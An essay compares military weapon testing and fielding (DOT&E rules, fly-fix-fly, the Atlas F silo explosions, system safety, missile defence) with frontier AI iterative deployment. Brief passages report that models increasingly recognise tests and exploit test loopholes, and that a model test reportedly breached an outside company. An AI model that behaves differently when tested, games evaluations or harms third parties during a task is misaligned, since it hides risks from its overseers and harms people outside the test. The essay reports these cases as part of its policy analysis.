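# Learning from use: fielding as testing in military software and iterative deployment of frontier AI

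## Testing before use and learning from use

Engineers usually finish testing a system before fielding it, which means giving it to the units or people who will use it in practice. Armed forces, however, have often put aircraft, missiles and software into service before testing was finished, then fixed the problems found in use. An early form of this practice is called fly-fix-fly, in which crews fly, engineers fix the cause of each failure, and the crews fly again. Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, defend a related practice called iterative deployment. They release a series of models so that they can apply what they learn from the use of each one to the safety of the next.

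Some faults appear only in use, so no test programme catches everything. The people using the system, or near it, are exposed to the faults that testing missed.

### Testing a weapon

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines the main kinds of weapon test in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and government testers carry out developmental testing while the design can still change, to find faults and check that the design works. The government runs operational testing later to find out whether the weapon is effective, meaning that it does its job in realistic conditions, and suitable, which covers such things as how often it breaks and how hard it is to maintain. In live-fire testing, the government shoots at the system, or with it, to learn what it survives and what it destroys.

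A radio can pass every developmental test when its designers operate it and still fail when a tired corporal has to set it up in the rain. Because of this concern, Congress defined an operational test in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether the weapon will serve "typical military users".

Congress also wanted weapons to be judged independently. In 1971 it required the Pentagon to report operational test results, and the Pentagon told the services to assign the tests to field commands independent of the developers, according to a history by the National Academies. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The President appoints the Director, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can report views directly to the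 Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The Director's role in developmental testing is only advisory.

The central rule, which dates from 1989, is that a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until its initial operational testing is complete. Low-rate production is a small first run that gives testers articles built the way the factory will build the rest and lets the production line start up gradually. So the usual order for a major programme is developmental testing, low-rate production, operational testing, a decision on full-rate production, and then full production and deployment, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*.

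The U.S. Code requires the Director to approve the test plan in writing and decide how many units the testers need. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except in jobs they would also do when the system is used in combat. Computer modelling or simulation alone does not count as the test. Afterwards the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress and the Secretary must have that report before the Pentagon decides on full production.

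However, the rule requires only a finished test and a delivered report, and an unfavourable report does not by itself stop production. The rule also limits how many weapons the Pentagon may build, but not when troops may start using them. Congress anticipated that the Pentagon might put a weapon into operational use before the full-rate decision, and in that case it requires the Director to report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. A unit can therefore lawfully use a weapon in war before the Director has reported on it.

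Smaller and faster programmes can avoid the rule entirely. The Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway fields equipment quickly by skipping many of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. In a June 2026 letter, also titled *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO asked whether Congress needs to require that oversight explicitly. The Pentagon, however, has been moving towards less oversight. The Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts at DOT&E in May 2025, and in November told the department to reduce test oversight so that urgent equipment would arrive sooner.

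Those orders respond to a real grievance. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing. GAO thinks the tests mostly reveal that plans were too optimistic from the start. Its remedy is to involve testers early and test in repeated cycles with users, which would let programmes learn from users sooner without giving up the tests.

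### Testing an AI model

Weapons are built one at a time, but a company can offer a finished AI model to millions of people at once. The decision to release a model matters more because there is no close equivalent of low-rate production to slow its spread.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how staff test a model's abilities and behaviour before release. In these pre-deployment evaluations, they look for risks of severe harm from cyberattacks, biological, chemical and similar weapons, manipulation of the public, and loss of human control over the model. For most of these risks, they compare the results with tiers set in advance. On biological weapons, for instance, a model reaches the middle tier if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. The company then weighs the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. If that risk is acceptable, it may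 approve the model for internal use and for release. Otherwise, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.

Monitoring starts at launch. Automated classifiers flag suspicious use, people review the flagged cases, and users and outsiders can report problems. When something goes wrong, a response team looks for the root cause and tries to remove it. The repair may be a new safeguard or an updated model. An update can cause a regression, a fault in something that worked before, and the company may then need to roll back to the previous version.

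Under this process, the company that built the model also decides whether the tests were good enough. OpenAI takes recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate", and it wrote the framework partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. But the framework has nothing like the report that the weapons rule requires from the Director, who is independent of the buyers and builders, before the decision.

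The tests are also harder to design, because a missile has a short list of jobs, while people will ask a general-purpose model for nearly anything. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of ability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may later draw more out of it. A model, unlike a missile, may also behave differently when it detects a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often tell a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

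### From the laboratory to general use

Between the laboratory and general use there are several intermediate steps, and each one changes who is at risk.

| Step | Weapon | AI model | Who can be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Parts and software on a test bench | Evaluations on the company's own computers | Staff, and outsiders if the test escapes its limits |
| Simulation | Virtual missions against virtual threats | Past conversations replayed through the new model | Nobody directly |
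| Instrumented trial | Flights or firings on a range, with recorders and safety crews | Chosen testers, with every action logged | Test crews and people near the range; testers and anyone the model's actions reach |
| Limited use | The first units to receive it | Staged release to a few customers | Those users and the people around them |
| General use | The whole force, and allies who buy it | The public | Anyone |

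Third parties can be at risk even during laboratory testing, the first step. In July 2026, a model test inside OpenAI harmed an outside company, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Simulation lets developers test a model without harming anyone, but its results are only as reliable as its resemblance to real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one method. Staff take recent conversations with an older model, remove its last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. They then count the bad answers. Where the new model would use outside tools, a second model simulates the tools' responses, because repeating those actions on live systems could do damage. The method also makes tests harder for models to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests,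 compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional evaluations.

Rare faults still get through. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If 700 million people each sent one message a week to a model with a fault at that rate, the fault would appear about 3,500 times a week.

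Weapon testers have trouble with their simulators as well. DOT&E (2024) assessed later software for the F-35, a fighter jet that US and allied forces fly, and found that the programme had not yet prepared or accredited its main simulator for those versions, so the testers had to rely on real flights. They first tried out new functions in tightly controlled events, then observed the jets in large joint exercises that the testers did not control, and finally flew dedicated missions against simulated enemy aircraft and ground defences. The exercises were closer to war than the controlled events and exposed new deficiencies, but they gave the testers less say over what happened. Each move down the table similarly adds realism and reduces the testers' control.

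### Supplementing tests and replacing them

Almost everyone who fields a system also monitors how it performs. The important difference is how much they already knew about the system when they started. Monitoring can supplement earlier testing or replace testing that was never done, and the two look much the same from the outside.

An invented example shows the difference between testing before use and learning from use. An army flies two hundred transport helicopters. A contractor rewrites the software that tracks each helicopter's position when an enemy jams the satellite signal, and the new code contains a mistake.

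Suppose the army tests the update fully. Engineers run it on a bench and replay recorded flights through it. Then a test squadron flies it over an instrumented range with the jammers on and a second, independent navigation set aboard. After ten minutes of jamming, the helicopter is 400 metres from where the software puts it. The engineers correct the mistake, and the error stays under 50 metres on the next flights. The testers also write down which conditions they did not try, including extreme cold. The army releases the update, records the position error on every flight and keeps the old version ready. In January a squadron in the far north reports errors of 300 metres. The programme office expects errors under 50 metres and knows that nobody tested the update in extreme cold, so it orders a rollback for that squadron the same day.

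Now suppose the schedule has slipped and the army releases the contractor's first draft after a quick bench check. It keeps the same records and has the same old version ready. The first crew to fly the new software under jamming is on a real mission, at night, in a narrow valley, 400 metres from the position shown on its screen. That crew is doing the test squadron's job without a second navigation set, and nobody has told it that this is a test. The software also still has the cold-weather fault, which will show up in January.

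Both armies could truthfully describe their monitoring in the same words. But the tested release's flight records reveal faults that a competent test programme missed, while the untested release's records reveal faults that an afternoon on the range would have shown, and only after a crew has encountered them. The records also cover only the conditions that happen to arise. If no enemy jams a signal for six months, clean records from that period don't show how the software handles jamming. The army may even get through the year without an accident, but that would show little more than good luck.

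OpenAI's simulation work is a good example of monitoring that supplements tests. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded in advance how often it expected 20 kinds of bad behaviour to occur, then measured the actual rates after release. Because the predictions were recorded first, the measurements could prove them wrong. Across the models OpenAI studied, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were far larger. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to its other tests.

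OpenAI takes a different approach to manipulation. In its framework, it says that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by measures like monitoring after release rather than by evaluations before it. For these risks, monitoring does replace testing. This is reasonable, since a propaganda campaign is spread over many accounts and may not be visible in any single answer. But it also means that the campaign's audience will be the first to encounter a failure.

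Many cases fall in between. The F-35 programme fielded an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in a software version that had no formal operational testing because it added no new combat capability. If the system works as intended, delaying it would have left pilots at greater risk of hitting the ground. But DOT&E also found that changes in later versions often disrupted functions that had worked before, and a change can do that without adding any combat capability. It is therefore useful to ask which questions had been answered before release and which were left for the pilots to answer in use.

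### Users and third parties

A user operates a system or chooses to use it. A third party does neither but is exposed to its failures. These terms are easy to apply to a kitchen appliance but harder to apply in military service.

A soldier who operates a weapon is a user, but he is under orders, usually cannot refuse a new version, and may not know what the testers skipped. An infantryman who depends on that weapon but neither operates it nor chose it counts as a third party, even though he serves in the same military. An ally that flies the F-35 is also a user, although no foreign partner took part in the software tests that DOT&E described. Allied troops who share the battlefield with American jets are third parties, as are civilians on the ground.

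With AI models, the users are the people who type the requests and the companies that build products on the model. An employee whose boss requires the tool is in a position somewhat like the soldier's, but can resign more easily. Third parties include a patient whose doctor consults a model, the owner of a website on which an AI agent acts, and anyone who receives a fraudulent message that a model helped to write. The fraud case has no close parallel in the helicopter example, because the model may have done exactly what its user asked while the harm falls on someone else. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and most victims of an incident that large would probably never have used the model.

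Users get some benefit in return for the risk, and some can stop using the system. Third parties often learn that a system exists only when it fails. The question for both military software and frontier AI is therefore when learning from use is sound engineering, and when it moves untested risk onto users and people who never agreed to take part.

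## Fly-fix-fly and why the missile programmes gave it up

Under fly-fix-fly, investigators work out the cause of a crash, engineers change the design or commanders change a procedure, and the fleet returns to service. In time, officials write the change into standards and regulations, so the designers of later aircraft also learn from the crash. In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson describes these steps and accepts that they worked as intended, making accidents with identical causes rarer. Leveson, an MIT engineering professor, is a leading advocate of the method that replaced fly-fix-fly, so her figures need checking against other sources.

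The main advantage of fly-fix-fly is that a crash proves the hazard is real. An engineer who wants to redesign a fuel line no longer has to persuade a manager that a fire could happen once a fire has brought down an aircraft. Designers also learn from accidents which of their assumptions were wrong, and Leveson credits accidents with improvements to much of the equipment that protects airline passengers, such as seat belts, oxygen masks and escape gear.

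Fly-fix-fly requires at least one failure for each lesson, and the lesson helps only if investigators identify the right cause. In the 1950s, they blamed most Air Force accidents on pilots. If an accident is put down to pilot error, the obvious fix is more training, and a cockpit design that makes the error likely stays the same.

### What the crashes cost

From 1952 to 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died, 3,822 of them pilots. That is about 514 aircraft and 570 deaths a year. Leveson takes the totals from a 1980 work by W. Hammer, which is the only source for them, but figures for other years make them plausible. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2006), a short article without sources, puts the losses for 1947 at roughly 500 aircraft and more than 500 airmen. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) gives a rate of more than 10 serious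 mishaps per 100,000 flying hours for the Air Force in the mid-1950s.

By the late 1980s that rate had fallen below 2, and in 1989 the Air Force lost about 50 aircraft. The Department of the Air Force's *USAF Aviation Class A Summary* (2026) lists 5 to 24 aircraft destroyed each year from 2016 to 2025. The modern force is much smaller, so the rates are a fairer comparison than the totals.

The totals alone don't prove that fly-fix-fly was a bad method. StrategyPage dates the improvement from the 1950s, when fly-fix-fly was still the usual approach, so learning from crashes probably helped. But the Air Force was learning by losing more than one aircraft a day.

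### Building a missile while testing it

Long-range missiles made this way of learning harder to defend. They had no pilots to blame, and the early ones blew up often.

The Air Force developed its first intercontinental missiles, Atlas and Titan, under intense political pressure to have a nuclear deterrent quickly. To save time, it built the missiles and their launch sites while it was still testing the missiles and training the crews. Planners knew that this would lead to many modifications and refits. They accepted the extra cost because they saw nuclear war as the alternative, and Leveson reports that they considered it a small price for the time saved. Thor, a shorter-range missile, followed the same pattern. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1964 that Thor's planners aimed for a first launch within twelve months while they created the bases and the operational force.

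This was a reasonable trade given what the planners feared, because a deterrent that arrived too late would be useless, while a refit would cost only money. But they had budgeted for faults that engineers would find and repair, and some faults were found only after they had destroyed a missile and its silo. No one had the specific job of looking for such faults. Each designer and manager handled safety in his own part of the project, as was usual then, and many problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed until it was too late.

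During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States relied on missiles whose reliability it had barely begun to measure. Charlie Simpson (2006) writes in *LOX and RP-1*, an article for a newsletter of former Air Force missile crews, that most missile units had only just begun to exercise their own missiles. The crews put every Atlas and Titan they could on alert and went back to the tests at the end of the year.

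### Four explosions in a year

The Atlas F stood upright in an underground silo with its kerosene fuel already on board. It also needed liquid oxygen, which boils away above about -297°F, so crews could load the oxygen only just before a launch. To find out how reliable the missile was, they removed the warhead, pumped in 18,600 gallons of liquid oxygen, raised the missile to the surface, simulated a launch, lowered the missile and drained the oxygen. Four of these exercises ended in explosions that destroyed the missile and wrecked the silo.

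| Date and site | What happened | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 1963, Walker site 1, New Mexico | Fire broke out while the oxygen was draining after a successful exercise | Contaminated oxygen, or broken bolts in an oxygen filter |
| 13 February 1964, Walker site 5 | Leaked fuel caught fire and burned wiring, which opened an oxygen valve | Poor design of a fuel line and a wiring panel, and an order that cut the cooling water to a diesel generator |
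| 9 March 1964, Walker site 2 | Escaping oxygen froze the lift cables until they snapped, and the missile dropped about three feet | The crew kept a valve closed and pressure built up in the oxygen tank |
| 14 May 1964, Altus site 6, Oklahoma | Oxygen leaked during loading and fed a fire | A misaligned oxygen connection; the fire spray also failed |

Leveson writes that four missiles blew up within 18 months of the 71-missile fleet becoming operational. Simpson, who drew largely on Senate hearings held in 1964, confirms the four explosions and dates them all within twelve months. The AllThingsAtlas Historical Center's *Site Accidents At Operational Bases*, an enthusiasts' history, also lists three destroyed sites at Walker and one at Altus. If Leveson's fleet figure is right, the Air Force lost about one missile in 18 to these explosions. Simpson, who worked on these missiles, calls it amazing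 that nobody was hurt.

The Air Force did learn from the explosions. After the fire at Walker site 1, it had crews test the oxygen for contamination before each exercise, but clean oxygen could not prevent the fuel leak at site 5. After site 5, crews had to drain the fuel line for 20 minutes beforehand, and engineers designed a valve to stop the leaks. Those changes did not address the pressure in the oxygen tank at site 2, and that site exploded less than four weeks later. No silo exploded for the same reason as an earlier one, so the repairs may all have worked. Silos kept exploding because the missile had too many dangerous faults to discover one explosion at a time.

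Some warnings came without an explosion. Walker site 2 had failed all seven earlier exercises before the crew loaded the missile for the eighth. Altus site 6 had just completed a large programme of modifications meant to fix the missile's early shortcomings. During that work the contractor had noticed trouble with the alignment of the oxygen connections, which was recorded as corrected. Repairs did not guarantee a safer system, as was also the case with the F-35's software decades later.

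Test launches of the Atlas F in California went badly too. The AllThingsAtlas Historical Center's *Atlas Missile 45F* reports that in October 1963 a stuck valve kept an engine from starting, and the missile fell over and exploded. *Atlas Missile 3F*, from the same source, describes almost the same accident six months later. If the same kind of valve stuck both times, fly-fix-fly did not even prevent a repeat there.

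Leveson also says that the Air Force retired the Atlas F after less than two years, mainly because making it safe would have cost too much. This account is probably too simple. The squadron at Altus served from 1962 to 1965, according to the centre's page on the *577th Strategic Missile Squadron*. The Air Force also retired Titan I and the older Atlas models by the middle of 1965. Their replacement, Minuteman, burned solid fuel, could launch almost at once and cost far less to maintain, as the historian David Stumpf explains in a collection from the Air Force Historical Foundation (2025). Still, at the time of the Senate hearings the Air Force expected to keep the Atlas F after the others had gone, but it soon changed its mind. The explosions may well have hastened the Atlas F's retirement, though Minuteman would have replaced it before long anyway.

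### System safety

The alternative to fly-fix-fly predated the explosions. Engineers had been asking for one since 1946, when William Stieglitz told a meeting of aeronautical engineers that manufacturers must design safety into an aircraft, just as they do performance and structural strength. The Air Force opened a system safety office for ballistic missiles in 1960 and published its first system-wide safety specification in April 1962, fourteen months before the explosion at Walker site 1. But the Air Force had been accepting Atlas F missiles from the factory since at least April 1961, so the specification came too late to shape their design.

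Other services had their own reasons to adopt the method. The Army, for example, was losing many people in helicopter accidents. In 1966 the Pentagon required a system safety programme on every development contract. In 1969 it issued MIL-STD-882, a standard for all the services, which it has revised several times since.

System safety starts from hazards, which the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (second edition, 1977) defines as conditions that can lead to a mishap. Fuel is a hazard in this sense if it is in the wrong place, but not if it is in a tank. Analysts start looking for hazards while the system is still a set of competing concepts. Once there is a design, they examine each subsystem, then the places where subsystems meet, and then the procedures for operating and maintaining the system. One technique, fault tree analysis, starts from an unwanted event,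 such as a fire in a silo, and works backwards to the combinations of faults and circumstances that could produce it.

The analysts then decide which hazards to deal with first. The standard has four grades of severity, from catastrophic (a death or the loss of the system) to negligible, and six grades of probability, from frequent to impossible. Early in a design, severity alone is usually enough to set priorities, since nobody can yet quantify the probability. Designers must eliminate or control every catastrophic or critical hazard. If they can't reduce one to an acceptable level, they must tell the programme office immediately and offer alternatives.

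The standard also ranks the remedies:

1. Design the hazard out, or control it through the choice of design.
2. Add safety devices, such as automatic protection.
3. Add warning devices, so that people can correct the problem or escape.
4. Rely on procedures and training.

Remedies lower on the list depend more on what people do at a difficult moment. A procedure protects a silo only if a tired crew follows it correctly, whereas a hazard that designers have removed cannot hurt anyone. Two of the changes that followed the Atlas F explosions, testing the oxygen and draining the fuel line, were procedures and belong at the bottom. The silos' oxygen sensors and fire alarms were warning devices, and at Altus both went off but the silo was still lost. Minuteman's solid fuel belongs at the top because it removed liquid oxygen from the silo altogether, though solid fuel has dangers of its own.

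Looking for hazards rather than causes also makes the problems seem fewer. The investigators found a different cause for each of the four explosions, but in at least three of them fuel or oxygen had escaped into a closed silo, a single hazard that several faults could produce. The Air Force knew that liquid oxygen was dangerous and had fitted sensors and fire sprays to guard against it. It was less prepared for trouble that spread from one subsystem to another, as at site 5, where fire damage to the wiring opened an oxygen valve. Analysts who worked backwards from "fire in the silo" might not have thought of snapped lift cables, but they would have had good reason to ask what else a fire could set off.

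### What counts as evidence

Under fly-fix-fly, engineers learn from an accident that a design is dangerous, while system safety requires them to act once they find a believable way the design could cause one. A safety engineer studying the Pave Low military helicopter found that if a radar circuit lost voltage, it would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude without warning the pilot. Knowing that two other aircraft types used the same system, the engineer checked with their programmes. The services quickly banned all the affected aircraft from certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected the fault. The case, which the Air Force Safety Agency presents as a success, shows how one analysis can protect three fleets before any of them has a crash.

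Evidence from analysis is easier to dispute than evidence from an accident, because a manager can call a fault tree far-fetched but can hardly say that about a wreck. If engineers make the repair and no accident follows, "it is impossible to prove that some particular design feature prevented it", as Stieglitz put it.

The benefit of system safety is therefore hard to prove. The Navy's F-4 fighter had no formal system safety programme, and through 1981 it had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flying hours. The F-14, whose airframe did have such a programme, had 5.77. The Air Force Safety Agency points out that this does not prove the programme made the difference, because the F-14 was a newer design from a different contractor and flew in different conditions.

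Accidents still count as evidence under the newer method, and the standard calls for analysts to study mishap investigations throughout a system's life. In *Safety-III*, a later paper on health care, Leveson explains that when an accident happens despite the precautions, it shows that the designers assumed something false about real use. She thinks people learn much less from success. Hospitals used a radiation machine called the Therac-25 hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with a change in how operators worked, gave a patient a massive overdose. The earlier treatments had shown only that the machine was safe under the conditions in which it had been used so far.

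### Leveson's rule for trial and error

Leveson accepts trial and error when people know little about a new technology because, she argues, experiment is then the only way to learn. Early aviators, for example, used fly-fix-fly because aerodynamics was not yet a science. But she thinks test pilots and experimental rigs, such as wind tunnels, should bear the risk rather than the public.

The missile programmes show that this can work. A warhead returning from a flight of 5,000 nautical miles enters the atmosphere at nearly 25,000 feet per second, and engineers did not at first know how to protect one from the heat. In the early 1950s two government researchers, H. Julian Allen and A. J. Eggers, calculated that a blunt nose would send most of the heat into the surrounding air. Wind tunnels confirmed their results at up to about ten times the speed of sound. To test at higher speeds, researchers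 used shock tubes, which could reproduce the conditions only briefly, and gas guns that fired small models at more than 25,000 feet per second, according to Stumpf's history for the Air Force Historical Foundation. None of these rigs fully matched a real re-entry, but a failed test destroyed only a model, and the researchers could try again the next day.

The Atlas F silos are a harder case. The crews knew they were running a dangerous test, and they had removed the warhead, which protected people far beyond the base. But they were ordinary operational crews working within the country's nuclear deterrent, and each failure destroyed a missile and a silo that the country relied on. A test silo would have met Leveson's condition better. The Air Force had test silos in California and lost missiles there too, but it put the Atlas F into service before it could use what it learned from those failures.

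Leveson also points out that chemical companies could learn from experience before the Second World War because their plants were small and changed slowly. After the war, plants quickly became larger and more complex, and an accident could do far more damage before anyone had learned from it. AI companies can fairly say that their science is young. Under Leveson's rule, that would justify experiments with informed testers on isolated computers, but not using the general public as testers.

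Her later paper allows more room for judgement. Doctors sometimes prescribe an approved drug for an untested use. Leveson says a good result in one patient does not show the practice is safe, and only careful studies can give strong assurance. Yet she would not ban the practice while those studies are unfinished, because every such decision involves trade-offs. These patients are members of the public, so her condition cannot be absolute. But a sick patient may have no better treatment and, unlike a bystander, stands to gain from the risk.

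### Hazards that nobody foresees

The main objection to system safety is that nobody can list every hazard in advance. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that in some systems the parts interact in ways nobody expects, and trouble spreads faster than operators can understand it. He concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, and that extra safety equipment can make them more likely by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

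The Air Force concedes much of this in its handbook, which includes a category called unidentified risk. The handbook describes this risk as real and important but impossible to measure. Accidents reveal some of it, and some is never found. All of it passes to the user, along with the risks the programme knowingly accepted. The F-14, for example, had a system safety programme but still needed 66 safety changes between 1973 and 1982, at a cost of at least $110 million. Some of those changes may have dealt with hazards that analysts found before any accident, but the analysis during design had clearly not been enough.

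Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that analysts usually cannot predict every way an accident might happen in a complex system, but argue that they don't have to. Removing a hazard prevents a whole class of accidents, including those that nobody has imagined. Designers can also limit the damage without knowing the cause, just as shipbuilders provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. The paper also argues that Perrow's warning about complexity applies mainly to backup equipment. Replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, or separating parts that need not depend on each other, often makes a system simpler.

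This is a good answer for the Atlas F. Without liquid oxygen in the silo, none of those four accidents could have happened, whatever the state of the bolts, valves and cables. It is a weaker answer when a system needs the hazard to do its job. The Space Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers, which allowed it to launch with known problems that engineers had not fully resolved, and many of its parts could destroy the vehicle if they failed. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that NASA could not wait for complete understanding before it launched.

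The reply also depends on designers knowing which disasters to prepare for. Shipbuilders can provide lifeboats because they know that ships sink. When a technology is too new for engineers to name the main ways it could do serious harm, hazard analysis has little to work with, and they have to find those ways by experiment. Leveson's condition matters most at that stage, because nobody can yet tell the people exposed what they are risking.

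## Spiral development, and missile defence fielded before operational testing

In 1988 Barry Boehm, of the defence contractor TRW, built a method of developing software around choosing which experiment to run first. He called it the spiral model. The Pentagon later adopted the name for its own way of buying weapons, and in 2002 it used the idea to defend a plan to put missile interceptors into silos before anyone had tested them in realistic conditions.

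### Boehm's spiral

Boehm, in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, divides a project into cycles and plans each one around the largest remaining risk. At the start of a cycle, the team writes down its goals for the next part of the product, the ways to build it, and the limits on cost and schedule. It compares the options, identifies what it is most unsure about, and picks a cheap way to find out, such as a prototype, a simulation or a survey of users.

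The answer determines the next step. If the team still doesn't know whether users will like the screens, it builds a better prototype. If the screens are settled and the danger is in fitting the parts together, it writes specifications and works through them in the usual order. At the end of the cycle, the main people concerned review the work and either commit to the next round or stop the project.

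Boehm's example is a set of programming tools that TRW built for its own engineers. In the first cycle, five people worked part-time for two or three months on interviews, surveys and cost analysis, which was enough to rule out a single shared computer because TRW's projects worked at different levels of secrecy. TRW built a prototype only after a second, larger study, and it committed a 100-person project to trying it. Projects that fully adopted the finished tools raised their productivity by at least half. But many projects whose products ran on other operating systems would not accept tools based on Unix, a risk the team had underestimated.

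Boehm wanted to avoid "code-and-fix", in which programmers wrote code and then repaired it until it was so tangled that every further repair was expensive. He was also wary of evolutionary development, in which users get a working first version and developers use their experience with it to decide what comes next. He thought this suited users who can't say what they want but will know it when they see it, but he found it hard to distinguish from code-and-fix. It also relies on the users' system being able to absorb unplanned changes.

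In the spiral model, fielding an early version is one option among several, and it makes most sense when the main risk is building the wrong thing. If the requirements are stable and an error would endanger the mission, the same reasoning leads to precise specifications and formal methods.

The spiral model depends on developers being able to recognise risks. Boehm warned that developers who were inexperienced or had bid too low might work out the easy parts in great detail and leave the hard parts vague, so that the project would seem to be going well until it failed.

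### The Pentagon's version

The Pentagon had usually defined everything a weapon must do, then taken ten years or more to develop a design that met the whole requirement when first deployed. In 2001 it made evolutionary acquisition, or buying a system in usable increments, its preferred method for all weapon programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Evolutionary Acquisition and Spiral Development in DOD Programs* (2006) explains that a first version might meet only 50 to 60 percent of the requirement. Experience in the field would then shape later versions, called blocks, until one met all of it.

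Strictly, spiral development was one phase of each block, in which developers, testers and users worked out together what the block should do, but people also used the term informally for the whole approach. The looser use hid an important difference: most of Boehm's early cycles consist of study and prototyping, before anyone depends on the product, whereas a Pentagon block can end with a weapon issued to troops.

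Buying in increments lets a programme use the technology that works now and leave the rest for later, whereas a programme that tries to do everything at once has to include technology that doesn't work yet. *Capability-Based Acquisition in the Missile Defense Agency* (Spacy, 2003) cites a military programme that began with key technology at level 2 or 3 on a nine-level scale of readiness, where level 1 is a paper study and level 9 is a proven product. The programme's cost grew by 88% and its schedule slipped by 62%.

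GAO approved of the idea but thought the policy lacked controls. In a November 2003 report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it said the policy did not specify how much had to be known about a programme's design and manufacturing at critical points, so officials could accept "significant unknowns" and carry on. The Pentagon replied that its existing controls were enough. Congress had a related problem, because legislators have little to measure a programme against years later if it began without a fixed final design.

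### Testing first or fielding first

People could read the policy to mean that a programme tests each increment before fielding it, or that it fields an increment in order to test it.

The Pentagon's written definition favours testing before fielding. The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), a study the Pentagon requested, describes each stage as a workable system that the Pentagon could field if it was "shown to be superior to existing capabilities".

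The Missile Defense Agency, which the Pentagon set up in January 2002, also planned to test first. It intended to deliver a new block every two years, and Spacy reports that a new technology had to reach at least level 6 on the readiness scale before it could be added to a block. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003) describes a plan with eight checkpoints, each with a list of what the agency should have done before moving on.

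But the plan also allowed fielding first. At the end of a block, officials could recommend that the armed services produce the system, that the agency develop it further, or that the work stop. They could also keep it as a test asset "with some capability available for operational use", so the same missile could be both a test article and a weapon.

The agency's idea of success made this easier. According to Spacy, a system would count as successful if what it could do was worth the cost, even if it did less than predicted. The next block would improve or replace it. This sensibly avoids wasting a useful weapon, but makes it hard to say what test result would keep one out of service.

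### The decision to field by 2004

The Pentagon developed the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system to protect the United States from a small number of long-range missiles. Radars and satellites track the incoming missile, and a three-stage rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into its path. According to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a history by the Washington think tank CSIS, the kill vehicle then steers itself into the warhead and destroys it by collision.

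On 11 December 2002 an interceptor missed its target, leaving the missile defence system with five intercepts in eight attempts. Six days later President George W. Bush announced that the United States would begin fielding the system in 2004. Arms Control Today's *Bush to Deploy 'Modest' Missile Defense in 2004* reports that the plan was to put up to 16 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, along with 20 shorter-range interceptors on ships. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld presented this as spiral development, in which the Pentagon would put some capability in place and improve it in successive blocks. He considered this better than having nothing, but also said he did not want to oversell it.

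In February 2003 Rumsfeld defended the plan before the Senate Armed Services Committee. He said it was probably a mistake to wait until everything was perfect, and that the Pentagon should put interceptors "in the ground, at sea, and in a way that we can test it" and learn from the experiment, according to Arms Control Today's *DOD Wants to Field Defenses Without Calling It Deployment*.

The rule against going beyond low-rate production before operational testing was an obstacle, so the administration asked Congress to treat the interceptors as research and development. Rumsfeld openly told the committee that the label mattered because the law required testing before a deployment but not before a "test bed", yet this test bed would offer "a deployable minimal capability". The agency said it would run operational tests after fielding. Democratic Senate staff called that backwards, since the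 tests are supposed to show whether a weapon should be deployed.

Senator Carl Levin had already said that it "violates common sense" to decide to deploy systems before testing them and showing that they work. Senator Dianne Feinstein wrote to Rumsfeld that missile defence should meet the same standards as any other fully operational weapon, and she did not understand how the Pentagon could deploy something that "may or may not work". Some Democrats suspected that the administration had chosen 2004 because it was a presidential election year.

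Thomas Christie, then head of DOT&E, took a position between the two sides. He supported spiral development in general and wanted new weapons to reach troops quickly, but he told Congress that "systems that go to war must be tested the way they will be employed".

Nobody had yet tested the interceptors that way. At the request of Levin and Senator Jack Reed, GAO compared the tests so far with the system that the agency meant to field in September 2004:

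| Part of the system | Evidence in April 2003 |
|---|---|
| Booster rocket | Every intercept test had used a substitute. Of two test flights of a new booster, one succeeded and one drifted off course, and controllers destroyed it 30 seconds after launch |
| Kill vehicle | Every intercept test had used a prototype |
| Cobra Dane, the radar in Alaska | The agency planned no part for it in intercept flights through September 2007 |
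| Software linking the sensors and weapons | Some ground tests, with the first flight test due in spring 2004 |
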